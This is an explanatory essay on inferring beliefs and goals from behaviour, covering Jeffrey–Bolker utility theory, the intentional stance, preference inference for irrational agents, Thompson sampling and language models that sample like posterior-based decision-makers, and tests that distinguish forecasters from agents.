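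Richard Jeffrey devised a theory without such gambles, and Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. The theory uses propositions, such as "it rains" or "I go swimming with friends", in place of states and prizes. Each proposition *A* has a probability *P(A)* and a utility *V(A)*, which we can think of as how welcome the news of *A* would be. If *A* can come true in two exclusive ways, *V(A)* is the average of their utilities, weighted by how likely each is given *A*. For example, the utility of a swim is a weighted average of the utilities of a swim with cramp and a swim without, and the utility of a swim with cramp depends in turn on the chance of drowning. Bolker assumes that every proposition can be divided further in this way, so every utility depends on beliefs.

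Bolker proved that *P′* and *V′* represent the same preferences as *P* and *V* exactly when there are numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* such that

*P′(A)* = *P(A)*(*cV(A)* + *d*) and *V′(A)* = (*aV(A)* + *b*) / (*cV(A)* + *d*),

subject to three conditions:

- *ad* − *bc* > 0, which keeps better propositions ahead of worse ones;
- *cV(T)* + *d* = 1, where *T* is the proposition that is true whatever happens, which makes the new probabilities add up to one;
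- *cV(A)* + *d* > 0 for every *A* that could be true, which keeps the new probabilities positive.

If *c* is zero, *d* must be one, so the credences stay the same and only the zero and unit of utility change, as in Savage's theory. Any other value of *c* changes the credences too.

Suppose that *P*(rain) = 0.3, *V*(rain) = −0.7 and *V*(dry) = 0.3. The average, *V(T)*, is −0.21 + 0.21 = 0, so *d* must be 1. Take *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.5. For rain, *cV* + *d* is 0.65, so the new probability is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 and the new utility is −0.7/0.65 ≈ −1.08. For dry weather, *cV* + *d* is 1.15, so the new probability is 0.805 and the new utility is about 0.26. The new agent considers rain less likely but dislikes it more. All preferences stay the same as long as no proposition has a utility of −2 or below.

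Unlike Baccelli's method, this one can't assign arbitrary probabilities. A positive *c* raises the probability of propositions with above-average utility, lowers the probability of those with below-average utility, and leaves the rest unchanged.

We can picture this result by drawing each proposition as an arrow from the origin that runs *P* units to the right and *P* × *V* units up, or down if *V* is negative. Rain is the arrow (0.3, −0.21) and dry weather is (0.7, 0.21). To join two exclusive propositions with "or", we put their arrows end to end, which here gives (1, 0). A proposition's utility is the slope of its arrow, so the agent prefers whichever of two propositions has the arrow further anticlockwise. Stretching, slanting or turning the whole picture preserves this order, provided that we don't reflect it. In the worked example, the tip of each arrow slides sideways by half its height,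 which gives (0.195, −0.21) for rain and (0.805, 0.21) for dry weather. The preferences fix the order of the arrows, but any direction along which every arrow has a positive length can count as probability.

If some arrows point almost straight up and others almost straight down, only one direction is left. This happens when utilities have no upper and no lower bound. If the worst proposition in the weather example has a utility of −4 and the best a utility of 1, the third condition confines *c* to values between −1 and 0.25, and the credence in rain to values between about 0.25 and 0.51. Both ranges shrink as the extreme utilities move further from zero. With no bound in either direction, *c* must be zero and the credence in rain is exactly 0.3.

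Broome points out that nobody has a clear account of what unbounded preferences look like from the agent's side. Unbounded preferences have no best or worst proposition, but neither do some bounded ones, and Jeffrey's exact criterion is hard to interpret. Jeffrey's theory also draws on more than choices, since it uses preferences between things nobody can choose, such as rain and dry weather. Broome therefore defends it as a theory of how good things are rather than of what to do.

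### Behaviour with no list of preferences

An observer of a language model doesn't start with a ranking of propositions or acts. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) starts from behaviour alone, but assumes the observer knows it completely, meaning how likely the system is to produce each output after any sequence of inputs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses "intentional stance" to mean explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as though it had beliefs and goals.

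To describe a system in this way, the observer invents an environment that receives the system's actions, returns inputs, and at each step may send a success signal that the system cannot see. The system's goal is to maximise the probability that success happens at least once. The invented environment represents both the world the system supposedly believes it is in and what it wants, and it need not resemble the real one. The description is permissible if the system's behaviour is the best possible in the invented environment.

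Every system, even one that acts at random, has a permissible description, because all behaviour is optimal in an environment where success is equally likely whatever the system does. McGregor and colleagues therefore ask whether some environment makes the system's behaviour the *only* optimal behaviour. They prove that such an environment exists exactly when the system is deterministic.

One half of the proof constructs, for a given deterministic system, an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible. The other half concerns randomising systems. Suppose a program answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the chance of success is *x* after A and *y* after B. The program succeeds with probability 0.7*x* + 0.3*y*, which is less than the larger of *x* and *y* unless they are equal. If they are equal, always answering A does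 just as well, and so does tossing a fair coin. More generally, a randomising system is a mixture of deterministic ones, so its chance of success is an average of theirs, and an average can match its highest member only if all its members are equal.

Beliefs and a goal of this kind are therefore compatible with a sampler's 0.7 but can't explain it. Something else must explain it, such as the soft maximiser's entropy term or a separate rule that requires sampling.

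The theorem applies differently to the network and to the chat program around it. Given the same note, the network computes the same two numbers, apart from small hardware effects. If we count those numbers as its output, it is deterministic, and some environment makes its behaviour uniquely optimal. The chat program draws a word at random, so no environment makes its behaviour uniquely optimal. But the result for the network tells us little, since it also holds for a clock. McGregor and his co-authors doubt that it is ever useful to explain a real agent by a belief that it must do exactly what it does. Their framework doesn't rank one description above another, and they suspect that doing so would require an account of limited cognition.

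Limited memory is another exception to the theorem. Suppose a driver has to leave a motorway at the second of two identical exits, but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he drives past both. If he turns off with probability 1/2 at each exit, he takes the right one a quarter of the time, which is the best he can do. The averaging argument fails here because he randomizes separately at each exit instead of choosing one fixed rule at the start. A language model doesn't have this memory problem within a single text, because its earlier words are part of the input when it generates the next one.

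Another example from McGregor and colleagues shows how an agent's goal can affect the belief an observer attributes to it. The agent needs to succeed only once. On its first step, it has a 0.9 chance of succeeding and moving to place X, and otherwise it fails and moves to place Y. The agent can't sense which place it is in. One button would give it another success in X, and a different button would give it its first success in Y. It should always press the button for Y, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. An observer may say that the agent believes it is in Y, or that it is 90% sure it is in X and has nothing left to gain there. Both descriptions are permissible, but the first puts its credence in Y at 1 and the second puts it at 0.1.

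### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent acts optimally given its beliefs and goals. Real agents make mistakes, which adds another unknown. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's skill and biases. The paper assumes that the observer has perfect knowledge of the environment and of a deterministic policy, and examines which pairs of planner and reward would produce that policy.

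Any reward is compatible with the observed policy, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy anyway. An assistant that tried to serve someone based on their observed policy could therefore do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some compatible reward is at least half the maximum possible loss.

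Scientists often meet this sort of difficulty by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits lets us compute the policy with one extra step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. They then construct three pairs that are hardly more complex than the policy. For a system that always answers A on the clinical note, they come to this:

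- it gets a reward of 1 for whatever it in fact does, and takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
- it gets a reward of −1 for whatever it in fact does, and takes the action with the lowest immediate reward;
- it has a reward of zero for everything, and a planner that answers A regardless.

Preferring simpler explanations does not let us distinguish a system that wants A from one that hates A and always chooses what it likes least, or either of them from a system that wants nothing. This matters because "it wants nothing" can seem like a modest hypothesis that needs no defence. The same problem affects sensible pairs of planner and reward. If we reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the policy doesn't change and the program is barely longer.

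These results assume a programming language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. One could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, but only by deciding beforehand which pair is sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable for a human is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that human error is systematic and intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to include every such detail. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so a reasonable pair contains information about whoever is judging.

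This part of the argument is weaker for machines. The shortest program for a chess computer's moves may well be a search procedure plus a reward for winning, which would make this reasonable pair about as simple as any other. But several other pairs would have similar length, including one that reverses the sign of the reward and has the search minimize it instead of maximizing it.

### Whether there is a fact beyond the choices

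*Constructivists* hold that preferences come first and that probabilities are only a way of writing down a pattern in them. *Realists* hold that probabilities describe a real psychological quantity. Elliott (2025) sets out both positions in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* and sides with realism. A realist thinks Anna and Ben have different opinions about the weather and happen to act alike, whereas a constructivist thinks "Anna" and "Ben" are two descriptions of the same psychology.

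Realists have to say which differences between descriptions are real, and some plainly aren't. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. If we replace every probability *p* by 9*p* + 1, Anna's belief in rain becomes 3.7 and her belief in dry weather becomes 7.3. If we also replace expected utility by the sum of (belief × utility − utility), taking the umbrella scores −6.3 and leaving it scores −10.8. Every score is nine times its old value, so all her choices stay the same.

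*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a recent draft, argues that Zynda's beliefs are Anna's old ones in different units. Physicists could likewise record lengths on a scale where joining two rods multiplies their numbers, and rewrite their laws to match. Under the draft's test, a new representation only changes the units if one fixed conversion takes each old credence to its new value, another does the same for utilities, and the two remain independent. Zynda's beliefs pass this test, but Ben's utilities fail it because a prize worth 1 to Anna is worth 0.5 to him in rain and 1.75 in dry weather, and no single conversion gives both values. The Jeffrey–Bolker change seems to fail as well, since it can give different new probabilities to two propositions that were equally probable before.

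The theorems don't show which camp is right. If we know only that the product of two numbers is 12, we can't recover the numbers or tell whether anyone multiplied them. McGregor and colleagues stay neutral on whether anything further makes a system a true agent, and count it as a strength of their approach that it permits many descriptions of one system. Realists have a clearer task when there is a mechanism to examine. A realist can say that something in Anna's head represents a 0.3 chance of rain and helps cause her choice, and we can sensibly ask whether something similar is true of a network. But the evidence for such a claim would have to include more than the choices.

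### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

An observer who wants definite credences and utilities has to add something, and each addition can go wrong.

The simplest extra assumption is Savage's, that some prize has the same value in every state. This is often reasonable when the prizes are small sums of money and the states are ordinary weather, and some tests of language models restrict utilities in a similar way. But if the assumption is false, no one can detect the error from choices alone.

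We can also take the credences from a source other than the agent's choices. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour usually take the environment as given and assume that the agent understands it. If weather records show rain on 30% of such days and we assume that Ben knows this, we can infer his utilities from his choices. For a pretrained network, the frequencies in its training data are a natural source of credences. But false beliefs can then look like strange desires. A network that overestimates how often doctors prescribe B would seem to favour B.

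Fixing the planner has a similar drawback. Many methods assume that people choose like soft maximisers, with random slips around the best action. Armstrong and Mindermann object that when people repeat the same kind of mistake, these methods treat it as evidence of what they want. They hope that a few weaker assumptions about planners and rewards will be enough, since people can judge one another's aims and often agree. But they call these assumptions *normative*, because observation alone can't supply them.

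Within Jeffrey's theory, the probabilities would be unique if utilities were unbounded, meaning that things could get better or worse for the agent without limit. The goals in McGregor and colleagues' framework don't meet this condition, because a probability of success lies between 0 and 1.

A more promising solution is available if the agent can influence which state occurs. Suppose that some action lowers Anna's credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.2 and doesn't otherwise matter to her. To keep imitating her, Ben would have to offset his unusual utilities with a credence of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 in rain and 4/7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.46 in dry weather. Probabilities must add up to 1, and these add up to only 0.86, so some choice involving the new action must distinguish Ben from Anna. Baccelli reports that many decision theorists consider this kind of influence the only solution based on choices, although it means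 that we can measure a person's belief in an event only if that person can affect it. He thinks instead that influence is sufficient under some assumptions but not necessary, and that agents who depart from expected utility are less exposed to the problem. For such agents, however, it is open to dispute whether the measured quantity is pure belief or a mixture of belief and other attitudes.

A final option is to ask people for their probabilities. According to Baccelli, the decision theorist Robert Nau thinks that true probabilities make sense only as a starting point that people disclose in words, with nothing to back them up. Asking no longer infers beliefs from choices, and it requires trust in the speaker. A language model's report of its probabilities is also an output drawn from a distribution, so it needs as much interpretation as the model's original answer.

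## Thompson sampling: drawing from a posterior as a way of choosing

An agent that wants only the highest expected reward never needs to choose at random, since always taking the best option does at least as well. But a system that draws its answers at random can still be choosing. Thompson sampling, which companies use to pick advertisements and recommend products, makes each decision by drawing from a posterior. William R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials, where doctors have to treat patients while they are still finding out which treatment works.

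### Two drugs with unknown success rates

Suppose a doctor treats each patient in turn with one of two drugs. Each drug cures a fixed proportion of patients, but she doesn't know either proportion. If she always gives the drug that looks better, she learns nothing about the other one, which may be better. Researchers call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after an imagined slot machine ("one-armed bandit") with several levers, each with an unknown payout.

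So far the older drug has cured three patients out of five, and the newer drug has cured the only patient who took it. Before the first patient, the doctor thought every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives her a *beta distribution* for each drug, whose two parameters are the number of cures plus one and the number of failures plus one. The older drug has parameters 4 and 3, so its average success rate is 4/7, or 0.571. The newer drug has parameters 2 and 1 and a higher average of 0.667, but its distribution is wider because it is based on only one patient.

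A *greedy* rule always gives the drug with the higher average, which is the newer one. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, set out the alternative beside it:

1. Draw one success rate at random from each drug's posterior.
2. Give the patient the drug with the higher drawn rate.
3. Add one to that drug's first count if the patient recovers, or to its second count if not.

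If the doctor draws 0.61 for the older drug and 0.48 for the newer one, this patient gets the older drug. The newer drug's success rate is below *x* with probability *x*², so the probability that the older drug is better is the average of *x*² over the older drug's posterior, which is (4 × 5)/(7 × 8) = 0.357. Thompson sampling therefore picks the older drug with probability 0.357 and the newer one with probability 0.643.

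These two numbers are the doctor's credences about which drug is better, and they are also her policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the Thompson policy as the probability that each action is optimal. The numbers also change with evidence as credences should. If she gives the newer drug and the patient recovers, the probability of the older drug falls to 0.238, and if the patient doesn't recover, it rises to 0.595. She considers recovery twice as likely as failure, so the weighted average of the two new values is 0.357 again.

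A soft maximiser with a temperature of 0.162 could produce the same probabilities, 0.357 and 0.643, from the two average success rates. If we multiply all four counts by 100, the averages stay the same but the uncertainty nearly disappears. The soft maximiser still picks the newer drug 64% of the time, whereas Thompson sampling now picks it about 99.8% of the time.

Russo and colleagues warn against the common misunderstanding that Thompson sampling draws a possible *result* for each drug. The method depends on separating uncertainty about the drug from chance in the patient. If the doctor instead imagined one patient on each drug, picked the drug whose imaginary patient recovered and tossed a coin when there was no difference, she would give the older drug 45% of the time. She would keep doing so however many patients she treated, because individual patients vary even when the success rates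 are certain. If the true rates were 4/7 and 2/3, she would continue to lose about 43 cures per thousand patients.

### One posterior and several decision rules

The doctor's posterior doesn't determine whether she should choose a treatment by drawing from it. Suppose she knows that a standard drug cures 60% of patients. Her credence is 0.6 that an experimental drug cures 70%, and 0.4 that it cures only 10%. She could give the drug with the highest expected success rate, follow a *plurality* rule and give the drug most likely to be the better one, or use Thompson sampling.

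| Rule | Probability of experimental drug | Probability of standard drug | Expected cure rate for the next patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected reward | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Plurality | 1 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.516 |

All three rules use the same beliefs and the same goal of curing patients. An observer who knew only the doctor's posterior couldn't predict which drug she would give, or whether she would randomise.

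For a single patient, the first rule is clearly right. With many patients to come, Thompson sampling does better because the doctor soon finds out whether the experimental drug works. If it does, she settles on it and cures 70% of patients. If it doesn't, she settles on the other drug and cures 60%. The average is 66%. If she follows the first rule and always maximises the next patient's chances, she never tries the experimental drug, so she never finds out whether it works.

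Russo and colleagues simulated a choice among three options that succeeded 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The greedy rule sometimes settled permanently on the worst option, because two early successes raised its estimate above the 0.5 of the untried options. Another common fix is to follow the greedy rule but occasionally pick any option at random, which wastes trials on options that are almost certainly worse. Thompson sampling instead experiments with options that might still turn out to be best. If two options have success rates of 60% and 40% after a thousand trials each, and a third has succeeded twice in five trials, Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

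### The score that makes drawing optimal

Expected reward never makes a random choice uniquely best, but an objective with a logarithm in it can.

Let *p(a)* be the credence that action *a* is the best one, and *q(a)* the probability of picking it. The chance of picking the best action is Σ *p(a)* *q(a)*. This sum is highest when *q* is 1 for the action with the largest *p*, which is the plurality rule, and is why a forecaster who wants only to be right shouldn't draw his answers. Now suppose the agent maximises the expected *logarithm* of the probability it gave to the best action:

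Σ *p(a)* log *q(a)* = −*H(p)* − KL(*p*‖*q*).

The entropy *H(p)* doesn't depend on *q*, and the divergence is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the unique optimum is to pick each action with the probability that it is best. This is Thompson sampling. In the experimental drug example, the plurality rule gets an infinitely bad score because there is a 0.4 probability that the best drug is the one it never picks.

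The same expression with its sign reversed is the average penalty in pretraining, where *p* is the frequency of the next word. Suppose engineers train a network on many records of drug trials, each labelled with the drug that was actually better. The network has the lowest penalty when its output for each drug equals the probability that this drug is better, given the record. For the doctor's data, those probabilities are 0.357 and 0.643. A calibrated forecaster of the best action and a Thompson sampler therefore have the same output distribution on every input. More data from similar inputs can't distinguish them, although it did distinguish the Thompson sampler from the soft maximiser.

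The calculation shows that Thompson sampling maximises a particular objective, but not why anyone should have that objective. A patient needs the better drug, and the logarithm of the probability is of no use to her. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) calls the method a heuristic and points out that it doesn't come from dynamic programming, the standard way of planning a series of decisions. It looks for the trade-off the method implicitly makes between using knowledge and gaining it.

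Two cases from Russo and colleagues show that this trade-off can be a bad one. In the first, a gambler with only a few plays should stick with the best lever he has found, but Thompson sampling keeps trying others. In the second, one of ten levers always pays £1 and the rest pay nothing. An eleventh lever pays between 5p and 50p, and the amount reveals which of the ten is the good one. Someone who planned ahead would pull the eleventh lever once and the good lever from then on. A Thompson sampler never pulls the eleventh, because it is not the best-paying lever under any hypothesis. Instead, it works through the other ten by trial and error.

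### When it makes sense to choose at random

A system can explore without making random draws, so their absence doesn't show that it isn't exploring. *Upper confidence bound* methods, for example, calculate the highest success rate that the evidence plausibly allows for each option, then choose the option with the highest bound. They explore because an option that has rarely been tried has a high bound. The need to explore therefore doesn't by itself explain why a system makes random draws.

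In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2021) starts from the argument that Bayesian decision theory permits randomising essentially only to break ties, and offers two rationales for randomising that hold despite it. The first is that an agent who is unsure what to do should take the option that looks best among those it knows, even if that option involves randomising. This seems to fit Thompson sampling well, because an ideal plan for a complicated bandit problem exists but is usually infeasible to compute, while drawing one hypothesis and acting on it often takes little computation.

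The second rationale is limited memory, as with the driver who can't remember which motorway exits he has passed. *Why Be Random?* argues that a random device helps such an agent even if it can work out the best course of action without any effort. The same could be true of a chatbot that answers the same question in a thousand separate conversations and remembers none of them. It can't deliberately alternate between two drugs, but drawing at random lets it recommend both. This may be the engineer's reason for randomizing, though, rather than the network's.

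Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, examines several defences of random choice and concludes that each is hard to accept without some difficult consequences. Here we need only the claim that an agent with beliefs and a goal can have a sensible reason to choose by drawing from its posterior, even if a more capable agent would not.

### A network trained to predict the best action

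*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a real counterpart to the network trained on labelled drug trials. The network was a transformer, the type behind most language models, and it was trained on artificial bandit problems with five options. Each option had an average reward between 0 and 1, and individual rewards varied around that average. The input was a record of up to 500 earlier choices and their rewards. The label was the option with the highest average reward, which the researchers knew because they had created the problem. They used the usual logarithmic penalty and never rewarded the network for the results of its own choices.

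Lee and colleagues then gave the network new problems, each with an empty record, and kept its weights fixed. At each step, software drew an option from the output distribution and added the option and its reward to the record. They measured *regret*, the reward lost by not taking the best option every time. Over 200 test problems of 500 steps, the network's regret matched that of Thompson sampling and of an upper confidence bound method, although nobody had trained it to explore. It explored because its predictions were uncertain at first and the software drew from them.

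A theorem explains the result by showing that the network's choices have the same distribution as those of posterior sampling, with the mix of training problems as the prior, if the network fits its training distribution exactly and the training data cover every relevant case. The training records must also be *compliant*, which means that whoever chose the actions in a record knew nothing about the problem beyond what the record already contained. An expert who knows the best option in advance breaks this condition, because her choices carry information that the rewards don't. A network trained on records that included such expert choices stopped resembling Thompson sampling and behaved more like a cautious method that avoids poorly tested options.

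The network did more than copy the method that produced its training records. In one experiment, the options' rewards followed a hidden pattern, so trying one option gave information about others. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which generated the records, did not use the pattern. The network learned to use it and had much lower regret than Thompson sampling.

When a task takes several steps, Thompson sampling can work poorly if the agent draws a new hypothesis before each step. The same difficulty applies to language models, which draw a text one word at a time. For example, an agent may start in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from either end, knowing that there is a reward at one end but not which. If it draws a new hypothesis before every step, it wanders back and forth and has a 1 in 512 chance of reaching either end in ten steps. An agent that keeps to its first hypothesis walks straight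 to one end and learns where the reward is. Russo and colleagues found that the advantage of drawing once per attempt can become arbitrarily large as such problems grow.

Drawing one step at a time can still work if each draw depends on the earlier ones. In the theorem by Lee and colleagues, the network conditions on its own earlier steps as if an optimal agent had taken them. After a step to the left, it predicts the next step of an agent who knows that the reward is on the left. A language model also conditions each word on the words before it, so drawing word by word can amount to drawing a whole plan at once.

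### A network that only predicts outcomes

The labels in that experiment identified the best action, so one could easily say that the goal was in the training data. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) uses no such labels. Its network predicts whether the next reader will click on a news article, given the article's headline and earlier readers' reactions to it. For each article, a program uses the network to generate the reactions of the readers who haven't seen it yet, one at a time, adding each generated reaction to the input for the next. The program then averages each article's real and generated clicks and shows the next reader the article with the highest average.

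For the newer drug, the network predicts that the next patient will recover with probability 2/3. If it generates a recovery, the counts become 3 and 1, and the probability for the following simulated patient rises to 3/4. If it generates a failure, the probability drops to 1/2. Over many simulated patients, the proportion of recoveries settles at a value that differs from run to run, and each run's value is a draw from the posterior. A network that only predicts the next patient's outcome can therefore carry out the first step of Thompson sampling, which is to draw from the posterior.

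Cai and colleagues prove that if the network's prediction loss is as low as possible, the program picks each article with exactly the probability that it is the best one. They assume that one article's clicks give no information about another's, and that the order of the readers doesn't matter. For an imperfect network, with *K* articles and *T* readers, the average regret per reader is at most

√(*K* log *K* / 2*T*) + √(*K* *D* / 2),

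where *D* is the amount by which the network's average loss on a full sequence of reactions exceeds the minimum. With ten articles and 1,000 readers the first term is 0.107, and if *D* is 0.001 the second is 0.071. More readers reduce the first term but not the second. If the network wrongly expects an article to fail, the program may never show it and so never correct the mistake.

The researchers tested the method in simulations built from about 11,000 real news articles, ten at a time. The versions that read headlines had the lowest regret, though the gain over ordinary Thompson sampling without headlines was modest.

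Another experiment used a synthetic version of the task and kept the same trained network, changing only the program around it. When the program generated a single reaction per article and chose the article with the highest, it kept choosing at random indefinitely, like the doctor who imagines one patient on each drug. When it averaged many independently generated reactions, it became greedy, because the average was just the network's best estimate. Only the original procedure explored well, although the network's predictions were equally good in all three cases.

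The goal also lies outside the network. The designers wrote a fixed function that turns each reaction into a reward. If they reversed its sign, the program would search for the articles that nobody clicks, but the network's probabilities would not change. Cai and colleagues point out that the same predictions can be used with an upper confidence bound method instead of Thompson sampling, so the decision rule is outside the network as well.

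### Language models as parts of a Thompson sampler

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, built the algorithm out of language models. One model keeps a written summary of what is known and how certain it is. A second reads the summary and writes one plausible hypothesis. A third acts as though that hypothesis were correct, and the first then updates the summary.

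A test of this used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on a bandit problem where one option paid out 60% of the time and each of the other four 40%. The results depended heavily on the temperature of the model that drew hypotheses. At 1.2, the system had lower regret over 100 rounds than classic Thompson sampling, though with only 20 runs. At 1 or below, the hypotheses too often favoured whichever option had succeeded most so far, and in many runs the system behaved almost greedily. So even when a model is given a description of a posterior and told to draw from it, its output distribution may not match that posterior.

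On a harder task, swimming up a short river against a current the swimmer sometimes can't overcome, GPT-4o failed, but the more capable o1-mini matched the classic algorithm. On a longer river, the system again had trouble planning. It also outperformed the other language-model agents at finding a three-digit code among 720 possibilities in eight attempts, without being told to explore.

One model draws a hypothesis about the world, much as a weather simulation might draw a possible tomorrow, and another model picks the action. The first model doesn't choose anything itself. Its draw is part of a decision because something acts on it in pursuit of a reward.

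### What ordinary text supplies in place of labels

These systems show that sampling can be a way of choosing, though not that every sampler chooses. A defender of the forecasting view can reply that the transformer trained by Lee and colleagues still only predicts, and that its goal came from the people who labelled the best options. If those people had labelled the worst options, the same training would have produced a network that sought out losses.

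The reply is correct about where the goal came from, but the finished system may still have that goal, just as people have many goals they got from teachers. A better argument for the reply is that the network would give the same probabilities if nobody acted on its answers. If it fitted its training data exactly, it would also never pull the eleventh lever, however useful the information would be, because that lever is never the label. The network seems best described as forecasting the best action, while the network together with the software that samples an action from its forecast and carries it out is a decision-maker with a goal.

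The labels needn't be perfect. In a task where an agent searches a dark room for a hidden goal, Lee and colleagues replaced the optimal actions used as labels with those of an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the network did about as well. But that agent had also learned from a reward, so its actions still pointed towards the goal.

Ordinary text isn't guaranteed to show the best action. A clinical note is followed by the treatment a doctor prescribed, which may not be the one that works best. Answer keys, worked proofs and the games of chess masters do come close to labelling the best action. For these, a pretrained network's probabilities approximate credences about which answer is right, and sampling from them approximates Thompson sampling, whether or not anyone intended to explore. Other text records habit, fashion or disagreement. If seven doctors in ten prescribe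 drug A because their medical schools taught them to, 0.7 is a good forecast of the prescription but little evidence of how well the drug works.

We could test for this difference by adding trial results to the note. A credence about which drug works better should move towards 0 or 1 as evidence accumulates, while a forecast of what doctors prescribe should stay near 0.7 for as long as they ignore the evidence. The test is less useful if doctors follow the evidence, because the forecast would then move too.

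Clinical notes also include orders for blood tests, which labels of the best treatment leave out. A blood test doesn't treat the patient but shows which treatment to give. A network that imitates doctors will sometimes order one, and so take an action that only provides information, which a Thompson sampler in the lever example never does. It may do this only because doctors do. But doctors have examined their patients, so their notes break the compliance condition, because a prescription in a note is evidence of symptoms that the note doesn't mention. A network that has learned to infer symptoms from prescriptions may also infer them from a prescription it has just drawn itself.

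## Tests that change what an output brings about

A belief and a goal can consist of the same probabilities, but they should respond differently when the world doesn't match them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this in 1957 with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists have tea on them but the man buys coffee, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought and the detective's is in what he wrote down. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* explains that a belief has a "mind-to-world" direction because its function is to represent the world accurately, while a desire has a "world-to-mind" direction because its function is to make the world match it.

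Michael Smith turned this idea into a claim about what people do. When someone seems to see that a door is open, a belief that it is shut tends to disappear, whereas a desire for it to be shut tends to last and to move him to shut it. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reply with counterexamples. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes the road is dry, and a fair-weather fan stops wanting her team to win once it starts losing. Smith could require the person to accept the perception as accurate, but accepting it is itself a belief, so his definition of belief would be circular. Lloyd Humberstone didn't mind this, because he thought Smith was not offering a definition. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, criticizes both Smith's account and Humberstone's own, and concludes that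 direction of fit concerns how beliefs and desires *ought* to respond.

An experimenter can accept the circularity because she needs only evidence. But the puddle is a practical problem for her, because a sentence in a prompt is also only an appearance. If adding the sentence doesn't change a network's answer, the network may have given the sentence no credence.

### Three interventions on the same answer

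Actions depend on beliefs and desires together, so an experimenter has to vary the evidence, the payoffs and the effects of the answer separately. Suppose the patient in the clinical note has infection X with probability 0.7 and infection Y with probability 0.3. Drug A cures only X, drug B cures only Y, and a cure is worth 1. Three systems answer A with probability 0.7:

- a forecaster, which reports the probability that A is the drug that would cure the patient;
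- a soft maximiser with a temperature of 0.472, which compares a 0.7 chance of a cure with a 0.3 chance;
- a Thompson sampler, which draws an infection and picks the best drug for it.

The table gives each system's probability of answering A after a change that it knows about.

| Change | Forecaster | Soft maximiser | Thompson sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab test proves infection Y | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
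| Curing Y becomes worth 5 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Drug B would also do harm worth 2 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1 |
| The pharmacy swaps the labels, so answering A delivers drug B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Nobody acts on the answer | 0.70 | 0.50 | not determined |

All three systems change their outputs in response to new evidence, so such a change doesn't show that a system has no goal. The response does distinguish the soft maximiser, which still picks a useless drug 11% of the time.

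Changing the payoffs leaves the forecaster's output at 0.7, but it doesn't always change the Thompson sampler's output either. If the sampler draws infection Y, it picks drug B whether the cure is worth 1 or 5, so an experimenter who only raised the value of the cure would mistake it for a forecaster. The sampler's output changes only if the new payoffs change which drug is best for at least one of the infections, as the harm from drug B does.

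Swapping the labels changes what the answer causes. This separates the forecaster from the other two systems only because those two pursue cures. A soft maximiser whose goal was simply to output the word "A" would stay at 0.7 in every row. Passing these tests as a forecaster therefore shows only that a system isn't pursuing the outcomes the experimenter varied.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

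*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that has found the most profitable price would choose another if its customers became more sensitive to price.

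Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse heads left or right, but because of some ice it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it heads left, with probability 0.3, so it heads right. If someone changes the cheese's chance of being on the right to 0.1, the two figures trade places, and a mouse that has learned of the change heads left. Worse ice, which makes the mouse slip three quarters of the time, has the same effect. If both change at once, heading right is best again.

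An ordinary causal diagram of this example has an arrow from the mouse's direction to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and his co-authors give each of these three variables a *mechanism variable*, which determines how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism for position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for direction is the mouse's decision rule. To test for an arrow from one mechanism to another, an experimenter changes the first and checks whether the second changes, while holding the rest fixed. In this example, the chance of slipping and where the cheese tends to be both have arrows to the decision rule.

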